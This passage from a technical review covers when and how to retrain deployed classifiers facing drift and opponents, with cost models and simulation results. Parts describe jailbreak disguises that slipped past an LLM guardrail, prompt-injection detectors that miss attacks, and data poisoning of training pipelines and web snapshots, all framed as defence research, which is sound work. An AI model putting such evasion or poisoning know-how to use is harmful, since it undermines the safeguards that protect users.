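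A new version can disrupt opponents for a while simply because it differs from the last one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that attacks prepared against one version of a detector succeeded 90% of the time on that version and 35% on a copy retrained with different random settings. A more persistent opponent, however, came close to the original 90%.

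Successful attacks may also be missing from the labelled data. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three publicly available detectors of prompt injection, in which an instruction hidden in a document or web page diverts a language model from its task. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the kind of attack. On the attacks they missed, their average confidence that the text was harmless was always between 0.99 and 1.00. A team that sends experts only the cases its detector is unsure about would almost never see such misses. It also needs some randomly chosen cases or reports from outside the detector.

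### Generating examples of a new threat

Recent traffic is a poor source of training data for a new threat. A new kind of jailbreak may occur only a few dozen times before anyone notices it, which is too few for retraining to work. Piet and colleagues' self-labelled jailbreak detector coped with gradual change, but it caught few prompts of types it had never seen. An alternative is to find a few real examples and generate the rest. This extends the proposal in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016) to retrain any classifier on attacks that a model of the opponent generates.

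*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG, a system that does this for a commercial guardrail from the security company Sangfor. The guardrail is a small language model that screens the messages going into and out of a larger one. Each update starts when Sangfor's staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples of it. Possible threats come to light through customers' reports, internal tests, published research, and a monitor that groups conversations unlike anything in the training data. The system then works in three steps.

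1. Several large language models generate about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. Many of the harmless ones closely resemble the harmful ones, so that the guardrail does not learn to block a whole topic or writing style.
2. The system checks the labels and runs the deployed guardrail on every example. It keeps all the examples that the guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about and some of the easy ones, 50% to 70% of the total.
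3. It trains a new guardrail from the same base model on the examples kept from all rounds so far. The new version replaces the old one if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and its F1 on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. Otherwise the system trains it further or generates new examples, and after a second failure a person takes over.

Keeping some easy examples matters because retraining a model only on its latest failures can make it overcorrect. The original guardrail caught only 43% of harmful requests about gambling, so most of its mistakes were on harmful examples. A new version trained only on the examples the original found hard flagged too many harmless requests, with a false positive rate of 8.8% compared with 1.5% for the usual mixture of easy and hard examples.

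A round takes 16 hours, or 24 if the new version needs further training, and about 2 of these hours are human work. The count starts when staff begin to confirm a threat, so customers are exposed for longer if nobody notices the threat at first. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours per threat and could handle three or four a month. Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little available text, for which the generating models could not write good examples.

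Ming and colleagues measured how well the system detected older threats over six of these rounds. The table gives the F1 of successive versions on test sets drawn mostly from real traffic, listed in the order the system learned the threats.

| Threat | Original guardrail | Just before its own round | After its own round | After round six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
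| Misinformation about territorial claims | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Requests framed as role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The guardrail lost almost none of its performance on earlier threats, as one would expect from a system that trains on all past threats each time. Its lowest score on any threat after that threat's own round was 95.2, for classical Chinese after the fourth round. It also kept its general screening ability. The final version scored higher than the original on five of six public benchmarks and 0.2 points lower on the sixth, where the score had dropped by 4 points in the fourth round before recovering.

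The second column of scores shows that earlier rounds of updates helped little with the next threat. Five rounds raised the score on disguised mathematics from 58.0 to 68.7, and 4,000 examples of that threat then raised it to 97.0. The guardrail's protection therefore depended on how quickly staff found each new threat and how quickly the system responded. An automatic trigger would not have found every threat. An existing method that updates only when inputs look unusual never updated in response to the two kinds of misinformation, whose wording is ordinary, and scored 18.8 and 70.1 on them.

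These scores come from fixed test sets, so they do not show whether opponents found a way around each new version. The best evidence on that point comes from published attacks that use the same three kinds of disguise but were not in the system's training data. The final version scored between 92.4 and 97.1 on them, which suggests that it had learned more than the wording of its own examples, although an opponent who studied the new guardrail would be a harder test.

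### Contaminated training data

An opponent who knows that a company retrains on incoming data can also try to influence that data. This is data poisoning, and its damage outlasts the attack, unlike evasion, where a thief who gets one payment past the classifier gains only that payment. If a thief gets many fraudulent payments into the training data labeled as legitimate, the next classifier becomes more likely to accept similar payments.

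Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, simulated an attack on a malware detector that retrains on a stream of new files. When altered malware labelled as harmless made up 2.85% of the data, the detector caught 86.0% of malware, down from 94.7%. The same files did no noticeable damage when labelled correctly.

Much of the fall probably came from the threshold, which rose from 0.60 to 0.79 while false alarms fell from 3.2% to 0.9%. The detector's AUROC stayed at 0.992, so the contaminated detector still ranked files about as well overall but flagged fewer of them. A company that sets its threshold on data it trusts might recover a good part of the loss without finding any of the bad files, although a stable AUROC doesn't rule out damage at very low false alarm rates.

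The usual first safeguard is to screen new data before training. Dolejš and colleagues trained three models on a trusted set, each using different features of a file, and admitted a file only if all three agreed on it. This removed 95.6% of the most heavily altered files, which had done less damage than the subtly altered ones. It also rejected 15.5% of the clean files. These probably include many of the newest and least familiar programs, which make retraining worthwhile, so strict screening gives up some of the benefit of fresh data.

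Screening has a theoretical limit. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study models that learn from successive batches of data without keeping old ones. They prove that if an opponent can contaminate a fixed share of all batches and push them in a consistent direction, no method in a broad class can guarantee that the model converges to the right answer. The contamination looks exactly like a real change in the world. If payments to a certain merchant arrive labelled as legitimate month after month, no one can tell from the labels alone whether the merchant is honest or its victims have not complained.

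An opponent who contaminates only a few batches is easier to stop. Hu and Duan's defence compares each update with the one before it, in a way that cancels the influence of all earlier batches, and skips the update if the difference is too large. Without that cancellation, a large change could mean either that the new batch is bad or that a good batch is correcting earlier damage. Hu and Duan prove that the model converges under this defence however large each contamination is. The rule could also delay the response to a real abrupt change, because that makes successive updates differ too.

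Trusted data gives a company information that the theorem does not account for. The fixed test set that guards against forgetting rare frauds also helps here, provided that staff have verified its outcomes and no outsider can add to it. It catches contamination that makes the model less accurate overall, but it can miss contamination that affects only a narrow type of case, because it may contain no examples of that type.

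Rollback, returning to an earlier version, works best when the company trains each version from scratch. SESG starts every round from the same base model, so discarding a bad round removes all of its effects. With incremental updates, the damage carries over into later versions, so the company has to return to a version from before the contamination and repeat every later update with clean data. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a corrupted example in a replay store, an archive of old examples reused in training, returns at every later update. The company therefore needs to record where each example came from so that it can find and delete the bad ones.

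The date data arrived is also useful because an opponent cannot change it afterwards. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) proposes measuring an attack by how long before training it began and how long it lasted, rather than by the number of bad examples, since an opponent may be able to add more of them easily. A company can use arrival dates to hold new data back for a while, so that complaints and corrections arrive before training. The wait acts like a label delay, and for the payments company with 1,000 payments a day and slow drift, each extra week would add about 0.007 to the error.

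Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation at the start of each round, partly to make the system harder to contaminate. Self-training has no such check, so it is probably the most vulnerable way to update a model when opponents can send it data.

### Predictable retraining dates

If the company installs a new classifier on the first of every month, thieves could prepare for the date. Most research on this comes from mathematical models of other security tasks, such as changing passwords, and their results conflict.

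In *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), a defender and an attacker compete for control of something like a password. Either can take control at any time, but each move lowers that player's score, and neither sees when the other moves. If the attacker learns nothing during the game, equal intervals are the defender's best choice among schedules that draw each interval independently at the same average rate. If the attacker finds out when the defender last moved, equal intervals do badly, because the attacker can move just after the defender and keep control for most of the interval. The defender does better with random intervals whose remaining length does not depend on the time already elapsed, because the time of the last move then doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. In the paper's experiments, waiting a fixed time and then a random time did better still.

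Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags (2013), in *Mitigation of Targeted and Non-Targeted Covert Attacks as a Timing Game*, change two assumptions and reach the opposite result. The attacker sees every defensive move, but each attack takes a random amount of time and fails if the defender moves before it is finished. The attacker should then start immediately after a defensive move or not attack at all, so there is nothing to gain from knowing the next date. If attacks succeed at a rate λ per day, the expected time under the attacker's control in an interval of δ days is

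$$\delta - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda\delta}}{\lambda}$$

Suppose that thieves need ten days on average to get past a new classifier. With a new version every 30 days, they have a working method for an average of 20.5 of those days, or 68% of the time. If the intervals alternate between 10 and 50 days, the share rises to 73%, because the long interval gives thieves more extra time than the short one takes away. With weekly updates, the share is 28%.

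Fraud and malware detection look more like this second game. Opponents can usually tell that a detector has changed, because their attacks stop working, and they need time to find new ones. But the model assumes that every update cancels all their progress. In the Android tests, an attack strategy fixed before the updates began still succeeded at least 88% of the time against detectors that received new labels every month, so the 28% is too optimistic for updates that contain only ordinary recent data. Opponents who keep several methods in reserve could also respond immediately, and random intervals would then do better again.

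How quickly each side adapts relative to the other may matter more than the exact dates of updates. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) studies people who adjust their behaviour to a classifier. If the classifier changes slowly, people adapt to each version, and its operator can choose a rule that allows for their reaction. If it changes faster than people do, the operator reacts to them instead, and in some cases this lowers the losses of both sides. The study covers only simple linear models and people with simple goals, so its results may not carry over well to criminals. Van Dijk and colleagues find that a defender who can move often and cheaply enough may make the attacker give up. This suggests that cutting the cost of each update matters more than hiding its date.

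The evidence against predictable timing is stronger for contamination, where the date that matters is when the company collects its data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) examined Wikipedia, which many language model developers use through regular public snapshots. An outsider could predict when each article would be copied, and a harmful edit that survives until then enters the dataset even if volunteers remove it soon afterwards. A company can take its training data from randomly chosen dates, or wait for corrections before using it, and still install new versions at equal intervals.

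## How often to retrain: costs and the best fixed interval

A company that updates its model at equal intervals has to weigh the expense of frequent updates against the extra mistakes a model makes when it goes a long time without one. To choose the interval, the company needs to know what one update costs and how quickly an ageing model loses money.

### What one update costs

Computing is the most visible cost of retraining and often the smallest. The hospital refits described earlier took between one and five minutes, although a large language model costs so much to train from scratch that developers prefer to update it. Labels can cost far more. Fraud complaints arrive without extra effort, but an expert has to examine each suspected malware file. Staff then have to test the new version, including on rare and old cases, install it, watch it for faults and keep the old version ready. Costs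 that continue whatever the schedule, such as storing the archive, don't affect how often to retrain, because skipping an update doesn't save them.

An update also spoils some predictions that were right before, as Öncel and colleagues showed with language models, and average accuracy hides this. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured how many predictions change when only the training sample changes. On each of nine chemistry datasets, they trained small neural networks on random resamples of the same molecules. Two such networks differed in accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 points, depending on the dataset, but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules. On one dataset with two possible labels per molecule, the networks differed by 1.8 points and disagreed on 16.1% of molecules, so replacing one network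 with a slightly better one would correct about 9% of the predictions and spoil about 7%. The training sets held only 300 to 4,700 molecules, so a payments model trained on millions of examples should change fewer predictions. Averaging several networks trained on different resamples cut the disagreement by 40% to 54% without lowering accuracy, but it multiplied the computation by the number of networks.

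Drift adds to these changes. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, updated a neural network with each new three months of apps. In one collection, an average update turned 3.2% of all malware from detected to missed and 0.48% of harmless apps from accepted to flagged. Harmless apps outnumber malware nine to one there, so the update produced about four new false alarms for every three new misses. When each update used all past and new apps, new misses fell to 1.2%. Without past apps, a penalty for departing from the old version's outputs, heaviest where the old version was right, lowered new misses from 3.2% to 1.1%. In a second collection, the same penalty cut new misses from 2.9% to 1.8%, but the share of malware caught also fell, from 84.9% to 81.3%.

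A company that rents a language model also faces this problem when the model is upgraded, even though it trains nothing itself. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a search result answers a query. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of judgements from right to wrong, even though the newer model agreed with human judges far more often overall. Moving from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0 did the same to 22.6%. Prompt wording also mattered. One Gemini upgrade turned 4.8% of judgements from right to wrong with one prompt and 11.5% with another.

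An update would be easier to check if we knew in advance which predictions would change. For language models, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single signal that reliably predicts this. Changes were easier to predict in the chemistry models. Prastalo and Jablonka retrained a network once more and sorted the molecules by how much its predictions differed from the original's, and the top 30% contained 58% to 100% of the changed labels. In a simulation of medical risk scores, *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) found the largest changes among people of intermediate risk. If a hospital's alert threshold lies in that range, many patients would therefore gain or lose an alert after a refit.

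Staff who work with a model learn when to trust it, and some of what they learned no longer applies when an update changes its predictions. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) discusses a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. Requiring a high score tends to limit how much accuracy an update can add, so a company usually has to accept some new errors on cases the old model got right and count them as a cost of retraining.

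### The square-root rule

Suppose that one update of the payments company's classifier costs $2,000: $100 for computing, $700 for experts' labels, $600 for testing, $400 for release and $200 for handling complaints about changed decisions. Suppose also that an ageing model loses $100 more per day for each day of its age, compared with a fresh one. Call the update cost c and the growth in the daily loss a. If the company updates every T days, the loss over one interval is the area of a triangle with base T and height aT, which is aT²/2. Adding the update and dividing by T gives the cost per day:

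$$\text{cost per day} = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{aT}{2}$$

Setting the derivative, −c/T² + a/2, to zero gives

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{a}}, \qquad \text{lowest cost per day} = \sqrt{2ac}$$

With c = $2,000 and a = $100, the best interval is about 6.3 days and the total cost is about $632 a day, split equally between updates and staleness. Shops can use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock, with the delivery charge replacing the update cost and the storage cost replacing the staleness cost.

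| Interval | Updates, per day | Staleness, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $2,000 | $50 | $2,050 |
| 3 days | $667 | $150 | $817 |
| 6.3 days | $316 | $316 | $632 |
| 7 days | $286 | $350 | $636 |
| 14 days | $143 | $700 | $843 |
| 30 days | $67 | $1,500 | $1,567 |

The daily cost changes little near the best interval. Retraining weekly costs only $4 a day more than the optimum, and an interval twice or half the best length costs 25% more. Errors in c and a matter even less, because the best interval depends on their square roots. If the company estimates a at twice its true value, it chooses an interval 29% too short and pays 6% more. If changed predictions added another $1,000 to the cost of each update, the best interval would lengthen only from 6.3 to 7.7 days.

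The number of cases a model handles matters more. A processor with the same drift but a hundredth of the payments loses an extra $1 per day for each day since its model was last retrained. If an update still costs $2,000, the processor's best interval is 63 days, so copying a large competitor's weekly schedule would waste money.

Like a label delay, time spent testing and installing a new version adds to the loss without changing the best interval. Here each day of delay adds $100 to the company's daily loss. A delay longer than the interval does more harm. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) simulated schedules in which a refit could not start until the previous one was in use, and such delays halved the number of refits. Under this rule, a company that plans weekly updates but needs eight days for each would update every two weeks.

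At the best interval, the total staleness loss since the last update equals the cost of an update. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) instead proposes retraining when the expected loss from waiting one more period exceeds the cost of retraining. If the payments company checks this every day, it waits 20 days, until the daily loss reaches $2,000, and pays $1,100 a day on average. This is too long because a refit improves predictions for many days, and the rule includes only the next one. With weekly checks, the company would refit every week, which is close to the optimum, so the rule's result depends heavily on the length of the period.

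### Estimating how fast the loss grows

To estimate a, the company can combine two tests described earlier. It trains a model once, for example on data up to the end of December, and runs the refit test on each later month, because updates recover only the recoverable loss. It compares the old and fresh models at the same false positive rate.

Suppose the company handles 100,000 payments a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and each missed fraud costs $100. Catching one more percentage point of the fraud then saves $1,000 a day.

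| Month | Average age of old model | Fraud caught, old model | Fraud caught, fresh model | Extra loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 15 days | 78.3% | 80.0% | $1,700 |
| February | 45 days | 75.2% | 79.5% | $4,300 |
| March | 75 days | 71.4% | 79.0% | $7,600 |

The straight line from zero that best fits the three losses rises by $100 per day of age. If the company compared the old model with its launch score of 80% instead, it would get a slope of $113 per day, and its interval would be 6% too short. The error is larger when retraining can't recover most of the loss. Ozechi's fraud detector could regain only about 0.02 of the 0.07 it had lost, so using the whole decline would overestimate *a* by a factor of 3.5 and make the schedule about 20% too expensive.

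Measuring shifts in the inputs cannot replace this test, as Ozechi's results showed. Similarly, Dasari found that 190 of 428 features had changed significantly across 590,000 card payments, apparently from the same collection, but the classifier did not get consistently worse. In that case, the estimate of a would be close to zero. It can also be close to zero because the model keeps learning between refits. In Dasari's simulations, a linear model that updated itself after every example did about equally well with any refit schedule or none. The simulations assume that the true outcome is known immediately, which is rarely the case with fraud.

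The losses may not rise in a straight line, which is another reason to repeat the test from several starting dates. The children's hospital model lost most of its accuracy around one date, so an average slope would fit few of its months. Loss can also level off. If the payments model's daily loss rose by $100 each day for five days and then stayed at $500, never retraining would cost $500 a day, and no regular schedule would cost less.

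### When refitting less often costs almost nothing

In retail demand forecasting, a is small. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten forecasting methods on daily sales of 28,298 products at individual Walmart stores and weekly sales of 15,053 products from online sellers. Each method trained one "global" model on all the products in each dataset. The models then forecast 28 days ahead for the daily data and 13 weeks ahead for the weekly data throughout a test year. Zanotti refitted them at ten intervals, from every week to never, using all the history available at each refit.

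Most of the models forecast sales about as accurately however rarely Zanotti refitted them. Even with no refits, their error rose by less than 5%, and on the weekly data less frequent refits often improved accuracy slightly. Forecasts of the likely range of sales were more sensitive to the interval between refits. On the daily data they got steadily worse as the interval grew, by up to 5% or 6%, but refitting every month or two was not significantly worse than refitting weekly.

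Zanotti estimated the computing cost for a retailer the size of Walmart, with 200,000 products in 5,000 stores, assuming a price of $3.50 per hour of computing. On daily data, the average cost fell from about $750,000 with weekly refits to about $250,000 with none. On weekly data, it fell from about $250,000 to $15,000. Moving from weekly to monthly refits on daily data saved almost 75% for the tree-based and linear models, but sometimes less than 30% for the neural networks. The remaining cost is probably for producing the forecasts, which a retailer has to do however old the model is.

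These savings are small for a company of that size, as Zanotti acknowledges. Spread over a billion product-store combinations, $500,000 is a twentieth of a cent each. A retailer sets its safety stock, the reserve against unexpectedly high demand, from the upper end of the forecast range, so a 5% worse range could easily cost more than the refits. For the daily data, monthly refits therefore look better than none. However, the estimate covers only computing, and a retailer that has to test and release every version would save more from refitting less often.

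Refitting less often can also make forecasts steadier, so a planner who has ordered stock for the first week of May is less likely to have to revise the order. Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, measured how much the forecast for the same date moved from one forecasting day to the next, adding a third collection, with daily series from finance, industry and other fields. For most of the global models, refitting less often made the sales forecasts steadier, and accuracy stayed about the same. The forecast ranges on daily data were about equally steady on any schedule.

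Global models can probably tolerate long intervals because they learn slow-changing patterns shared by thousands of products, such as the effect of a weekend or how sales follow their recent average. One more week of data hardly alters an estimate based on millions of records. The models also receive each product's latest sales as inputs, so a forecast can follow a rise in demand without a refit. Zanotti compared them with exponential smoothing, a classical method that fits a separate model to each product and weights recent sales most heavily. With fewer refits, its forecasts also became steadier, but they lost accuracy. Spiliotis and Petropoulos had earlier found that exponential smoothing kept its accuracy when refitted less often, so it is not settled whether it needs more frequent refits than global models.

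The retail result would not carry over to settings where the shared patterns themselves change. Zanotti attributes the steady accuracy partly to stable demand and notes that other data may not be so stable. In the emergency department, bed error was already worse with refits two months apart, and one of the capacity forecasts in *Prepared for the Unknown* also did better with monthly refits. The fraud and malware examples differ even more from the retail case, because opponents deliberately change the patterns a model has learned.

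### Forecasting the value of a refit

The square-root rule assumes that the past rate of loss will continue. A company can instead reconsider the decision in every period, using what it has learned so far. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) introduced an early method of this kind, called CARA. It estimates the staleness cost from the model's errors on recent labelled examples, giving more weight to examples that resemble the cases customers ask about. For example, a house-price model that has become inaccurate for studio flats does not need retraining if customers only want valuations of mansions.

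CARA has three versions. One refits when the current staleness cost passes a threshold, another refits when the accumulated staleness cost does, and the third refits at a fixed interval. Each uses the threshold or interval that would have given the lowest total cost on past data. On records of electricity prices, flight delays and forest cover, the current-cost version had total costs 6% to 26% above those of the best schedule chosen with hindsight, compared with 74% to 286% for a common drift detector that ignores the cost of retraining. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis also tried the rule that looks one period ahead. It refitted less often than the best schedule on all nine of their test streams, as the payments example would suggest.

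Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, argue that CARA depends on the task staying equally difficult and the data nearly unchanged. They define the problem more generally. At each of T periods, the company either refits the model or keeps it. If $pe_{i,t}$ is the error rate in period t of a model trained in period i, and r(t) is the latest period in which the company refitted, the cost to minimise is

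$$\alpha \times (\text{number of refits}) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} pe_{r(t),\,t}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{eN}$$

Here e is the cost of one error and N is the number of predictions per period. For the payments company, c is $2,000, e is $100 and N is 100,000 a day, so α is 0.0002. A refit pays for itself if it prevents 20 errors, which means the reductions in the daily error rate over the following days must add up to 0.02 percentage points.

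Regol and colleagues prove a limit on how many refits the best schedule can contain. If training a model one period later changes its error in any period by at most L, the best number of refits is at most

$$T - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$$

With eight periods and L = 0.01, the limit is four refits when α is 0.1 and none when α is 0.9. The limit is useful mainly when the horizon is short and refits are expensive. Over 100 periods with α = 0.1, it allows 96 refits, whereas the square-root rule gives about 22 if drift is steady at the rate L.

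To choose when to refit, their method forecasts the missing error rates, including those of models that don't exist yet. In the main experiments it starts with models from eight past periods, each scored on its own period and later ones, for about three dozen scores in total. A linear regression predicts each error rate from the training date, the test date, the gap between them and a measure of how far the data has shifted. The method treats each prediction as uncertain and updates the regression as new scores arrive. In each period it estimates the range of possible total costs for refitting now and for keeping the current model. It picks the option with the lower 95th percentile, the cost that option should exceed only one time in twenty. Using the median cost instead gave slightly worse results on five of the six datasets in that comparison.

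They tested the method on five real datasets and two simulated ones, with α ranging from zero to the value at which even a perfect planner would never refit. The table gives each method's total cost over that range as a percentage above the perfect planner's, calculated from their results. The CARA threshold and drift detector columns show whichever version did best on each dataset.

| Task | Forecasting method | CARA, threshold | CARA, fixed interval | Drift detector |
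|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 6.5% | 12.1% | 19.7% | 16.0% |
| Flight delays | 2.5% | 2.0% | 7.9% | 18.2% |
| Wildlife photographs | 22.1% | 55.9% | 50.3% | 49.6% |
| Fake restaurant reviews | 1.4% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Game critiques | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Simulated covariate shift | 2.8% | 3.1% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Simulated concept drift | 6.5% | 15.8% | 27.6% | 20.1% |

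The forecasting method was best on every dataset except flight delays, where CARA was slightly ahead. It beat CARA's threshold version by less than half a point on the reviews, the critiques and the simulated covariate shift. The gains were large on electricity prices, wildlife photographs and simulated concept drift. Even there, the method could refit too rarely. On the electricity data with a small penalty for refitting (α = 0.1), it refitted 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy, while the perfect planner refitted 5.6 times and reached 83%.

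A company may find α hard to estimate because it has to put a price on both errors and refits. On the game critiques, only a large mistake in α raised the total cost by more than 1%, and overestimating α raised it more than underestimating did. But all the methods came within a few per cent of the perfect planner on that dataset, so a wrong α could have had only a small effect there.

Retraining at a fixed interval did worse than CARA's thresholds on six of the seven datasets, and it cost at least 19% more than the perfect planner on four of them. This was partly because the interval had to be chosen from only a few past periods. On the electricity data, the model was refitted once whether α was 0.1 or 0.9, although a refit cost nine times as much at 0.9.

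## What irregular retraining costs, and when it pays

Few teams retrain at exactly equal intervals. Some updates are late because a test failed or the engineer who runs them was away. Some teams have no fixed schedule and refit when a monitor detects a change. Others plan uneven intervals, such as daily refits before Christmas and monthly ones in spring. Unplanned delays only do harm, but a trigger or a deliberately uneven plan can be cheaper than equal intervals when the speed of drift varies.

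### The price of unevenness under steady drift

The square-root rule assumed that the payments company updates its model every T days. If the intervals vary, the long ones do more than their share of harm, because the model gets older during them and they also cover more days. A model that serves for T days has an average age of T/2, and weighting each interval by its length gives

$$\text{average age} = \frac{E[T^2]}{2E[T]} = \frac{m}{2}\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{m^2}\right)$$

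where m is the mean interval and s is the standard deviation of the intervals. The ratio s/m is the coefficient of variation. Two schedules with the same number of updates a year have the same update costs, but the model is older on average under the more uneven one. With the earlier figures of $2,000 per update and $100 a day for each day of age, schedules with a mean interval of six days compare as follows:

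| Intervals | Average age | Updates, per day | Staleness, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6 days | 3.0 days | $333 | $300 | $633 |
| Alternating 5 and 7 days | 3.1 days | $333 | $308 | $642 |
| Alternating 2 and 10 days | 4.3 days | $333 | $433 | $767 |
| Random, same chance of an update every day | 6.0 days | $333 | $600 | $933 |

Retraining a day off schedule hardly matters. A random schedule like the one in the last row hides the date of the next update from an attacker, which here costs $300 a day.

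Skipping an update costs more than delaying one. If the company plans weekly updates but skips every fourth, it pays about $739 a day instead of $636, even though it saves a quarter of the update costs. Three evenly spaced updates over the same four weeks would cost $681 a day, so more than half of the extra cost comes from the uneven spacing.

The same holds for any loss curve where the daily loss does not fall as the model ages. No uneven schedule beats an even one with the same number of updates, because moving a day from a long interval to a short one replaces an older model's loss with a younger model's. Irregular timing helps only if the company has some information about when losses will be high.

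### When a trigger beats the calendar

Suppose the payments model does not age gradually. Instead, thieves find a new trick about once every 100 days, and the trick costs the company $3,000 a day until it refits the model. With a refit every T days, the trick works for T/2 days on average, so the cost per day is

$$\frac{2000}{T} + \frac{3000}{100}\cdot\frac{T}{2}$$

Refitting every 11.5 days gives the lowest cost, about $346 a day. Nearly eight in nine of these refits are wasted, because nothing has changed since the previous one.

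A monitor that raised an alarm only when a trick appeared would avoid the waste, but real monitors also raise false alarms. With one false alarm every 50 days, the company refits three times in 100 days, which costs an average of $60 a day. Each day the monitor takes to detect the trick raises that average by $30. Refitting on alarms is therefore cheaper than refitting on the calendar if the monitor detects the trick within about 9.5 days. With a false alarm every ten days, the limit falls to about 4 days, and with one every six days, the refits alone cost more than the calendar does. These limits ignore the chance that a false alarm comes just after a trick appears.

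Late labels and slow installation do not change the comparison, because they delay scheduled and triggered refits equally. If fraud labels take 30 days, both approaches cost $900 a day more. The 9.5 days available for detecting the change start when evidence of it begins to arrive.

Missed changes can cost more than false alarms. A monitor that detects every trick within two days costs $120 a day in total. If it misses one trick in ten, each missed trick keeps working until the next false alarm prompts a refit, 50 days later on average, and the total rises to about $262 a day. Adding a refit every 30 days, whatever the monitor reports, lowers the total to about $216 a day, including $67 for the extra refits.

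A trigger has no such advantage under steady drift. Chance variation in the error rate partly determines when it fires, so the company has the disadvantage of uneven retraining intervals. A monitor designed to find sudden jumps may not fire at all.

### Triggers and calendars in 3,933 simulated runs

Dasari compared triggered retraining with scheduled retraining in 3,933 runs, using logistic regression, a linear classifier. In each run, the model predicted one example at a time and received the true label immediately afterwards. The synthetic streams had 10,000 examples, and the rule linking inputs to labels changed halfway through, either all at once, gradually over 1,000 examples, or back and forth every 1,000 examples. Dasari also imposed these patterns on streams of 50,000 real examples, drawn either from network traffic, which the model classified as harmless or malicious, or from loans,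 which it classified as repaid or defaulted. Each policy could refit the model at most 5, 10 or 20 times per run. A new version took effect only after a delay, which was 11 to 520 examples in the main runs, and no other refit could start in the meantime.

The calendar spread its budget evenly over the stream. One trigger fired when the model got more than 27% of its latest 200 predictions wrong. The other used ADWIN (adaptive windowing), a standard drift detector that keeps a window of recent errors and tries cutting it at different points. If the error rates before and after a cut differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, ADWIN reports a change and drops the older part.

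When the model stayed frozen between refits, retraining on a calendar schedule worked best after abrupt and gradual changes. The table gives accuracy on the synthetic data after the change, averaged over the budgets and delays.

| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
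| Never refitted | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

On the network traffic, retraining on a fixed schedule beat retraining triggered by ADWIN by up to 27 points after an abrupt change, though Dasari had only three versions of each real stream. When the rule switched back and forth, the error-threshold trigger beat the fixed schedule by 4 points, a lead small enough to be chance. If the lead is real, it is probably because an alarm tends to follow each switch, while a scheduled date matches one only by luck.

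The error-threshold trigger did badly mainly because it used most of its refits too early. Between 66% and 77% of them came before the change, when they could not help. With the shorter delays it made an average of 11.7 refits before the change, which is the average of the three budgets, so it had none left afterward. The 27% threshold was too close to the model's normal error rate of 23.8%. Over 200 predictions, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 3 points, so a window would exceed the threshold about one time in seven with no drift. Dasari had chosen the threshold in calibration runs, but a setting that rarely triggered refits on one stream used up the budget on another.

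ADWIN had the opposite problem. Under gradual change, the error rate rose too slowly to produce a clear difference between older and newer errors, and ADWIN used only 30% of its budget.

Deployment latency is the time between starting a refit and using the new version. With a latency of 520 examples, the calendar used an average of 83% of its budget, the error threshold 77% and ADWIN 23%, partly because refits already under way blocked new ones. Even so, the calendar lost less than a point of accuracy after abrupt and gradual changes. The error-threshold trigger's accuracy after an abrupt change rose from 49.3% with short delays to 71.7% with long ones, slightly above the calendar's average of 70.3%. The long delay had kept many false alarms from starting refits, so the trigger still had refits left when the change came. A minimum gap between refits would probably have had the same effect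 without delaying deployment. The study is therefore good evidence against triggers that can use up a fixed budget on noise, but weaker evidence against triggers in general.

When the model also learned from every example as it arrived, all the policies, including never refitting, finished within 1.5 points of each other on each dataset. On the synthetic data, this held for delays from 3 to 2,050 examples. Incremental updates without any refits reached 77.4% on the synthetic data, compared with 65.8% for calendar refits with the model frozen in between. These results depend on immediate labels and a simple model, because a linear model can follow a new rule after a few hundred small corrections, while a large neural network might not.

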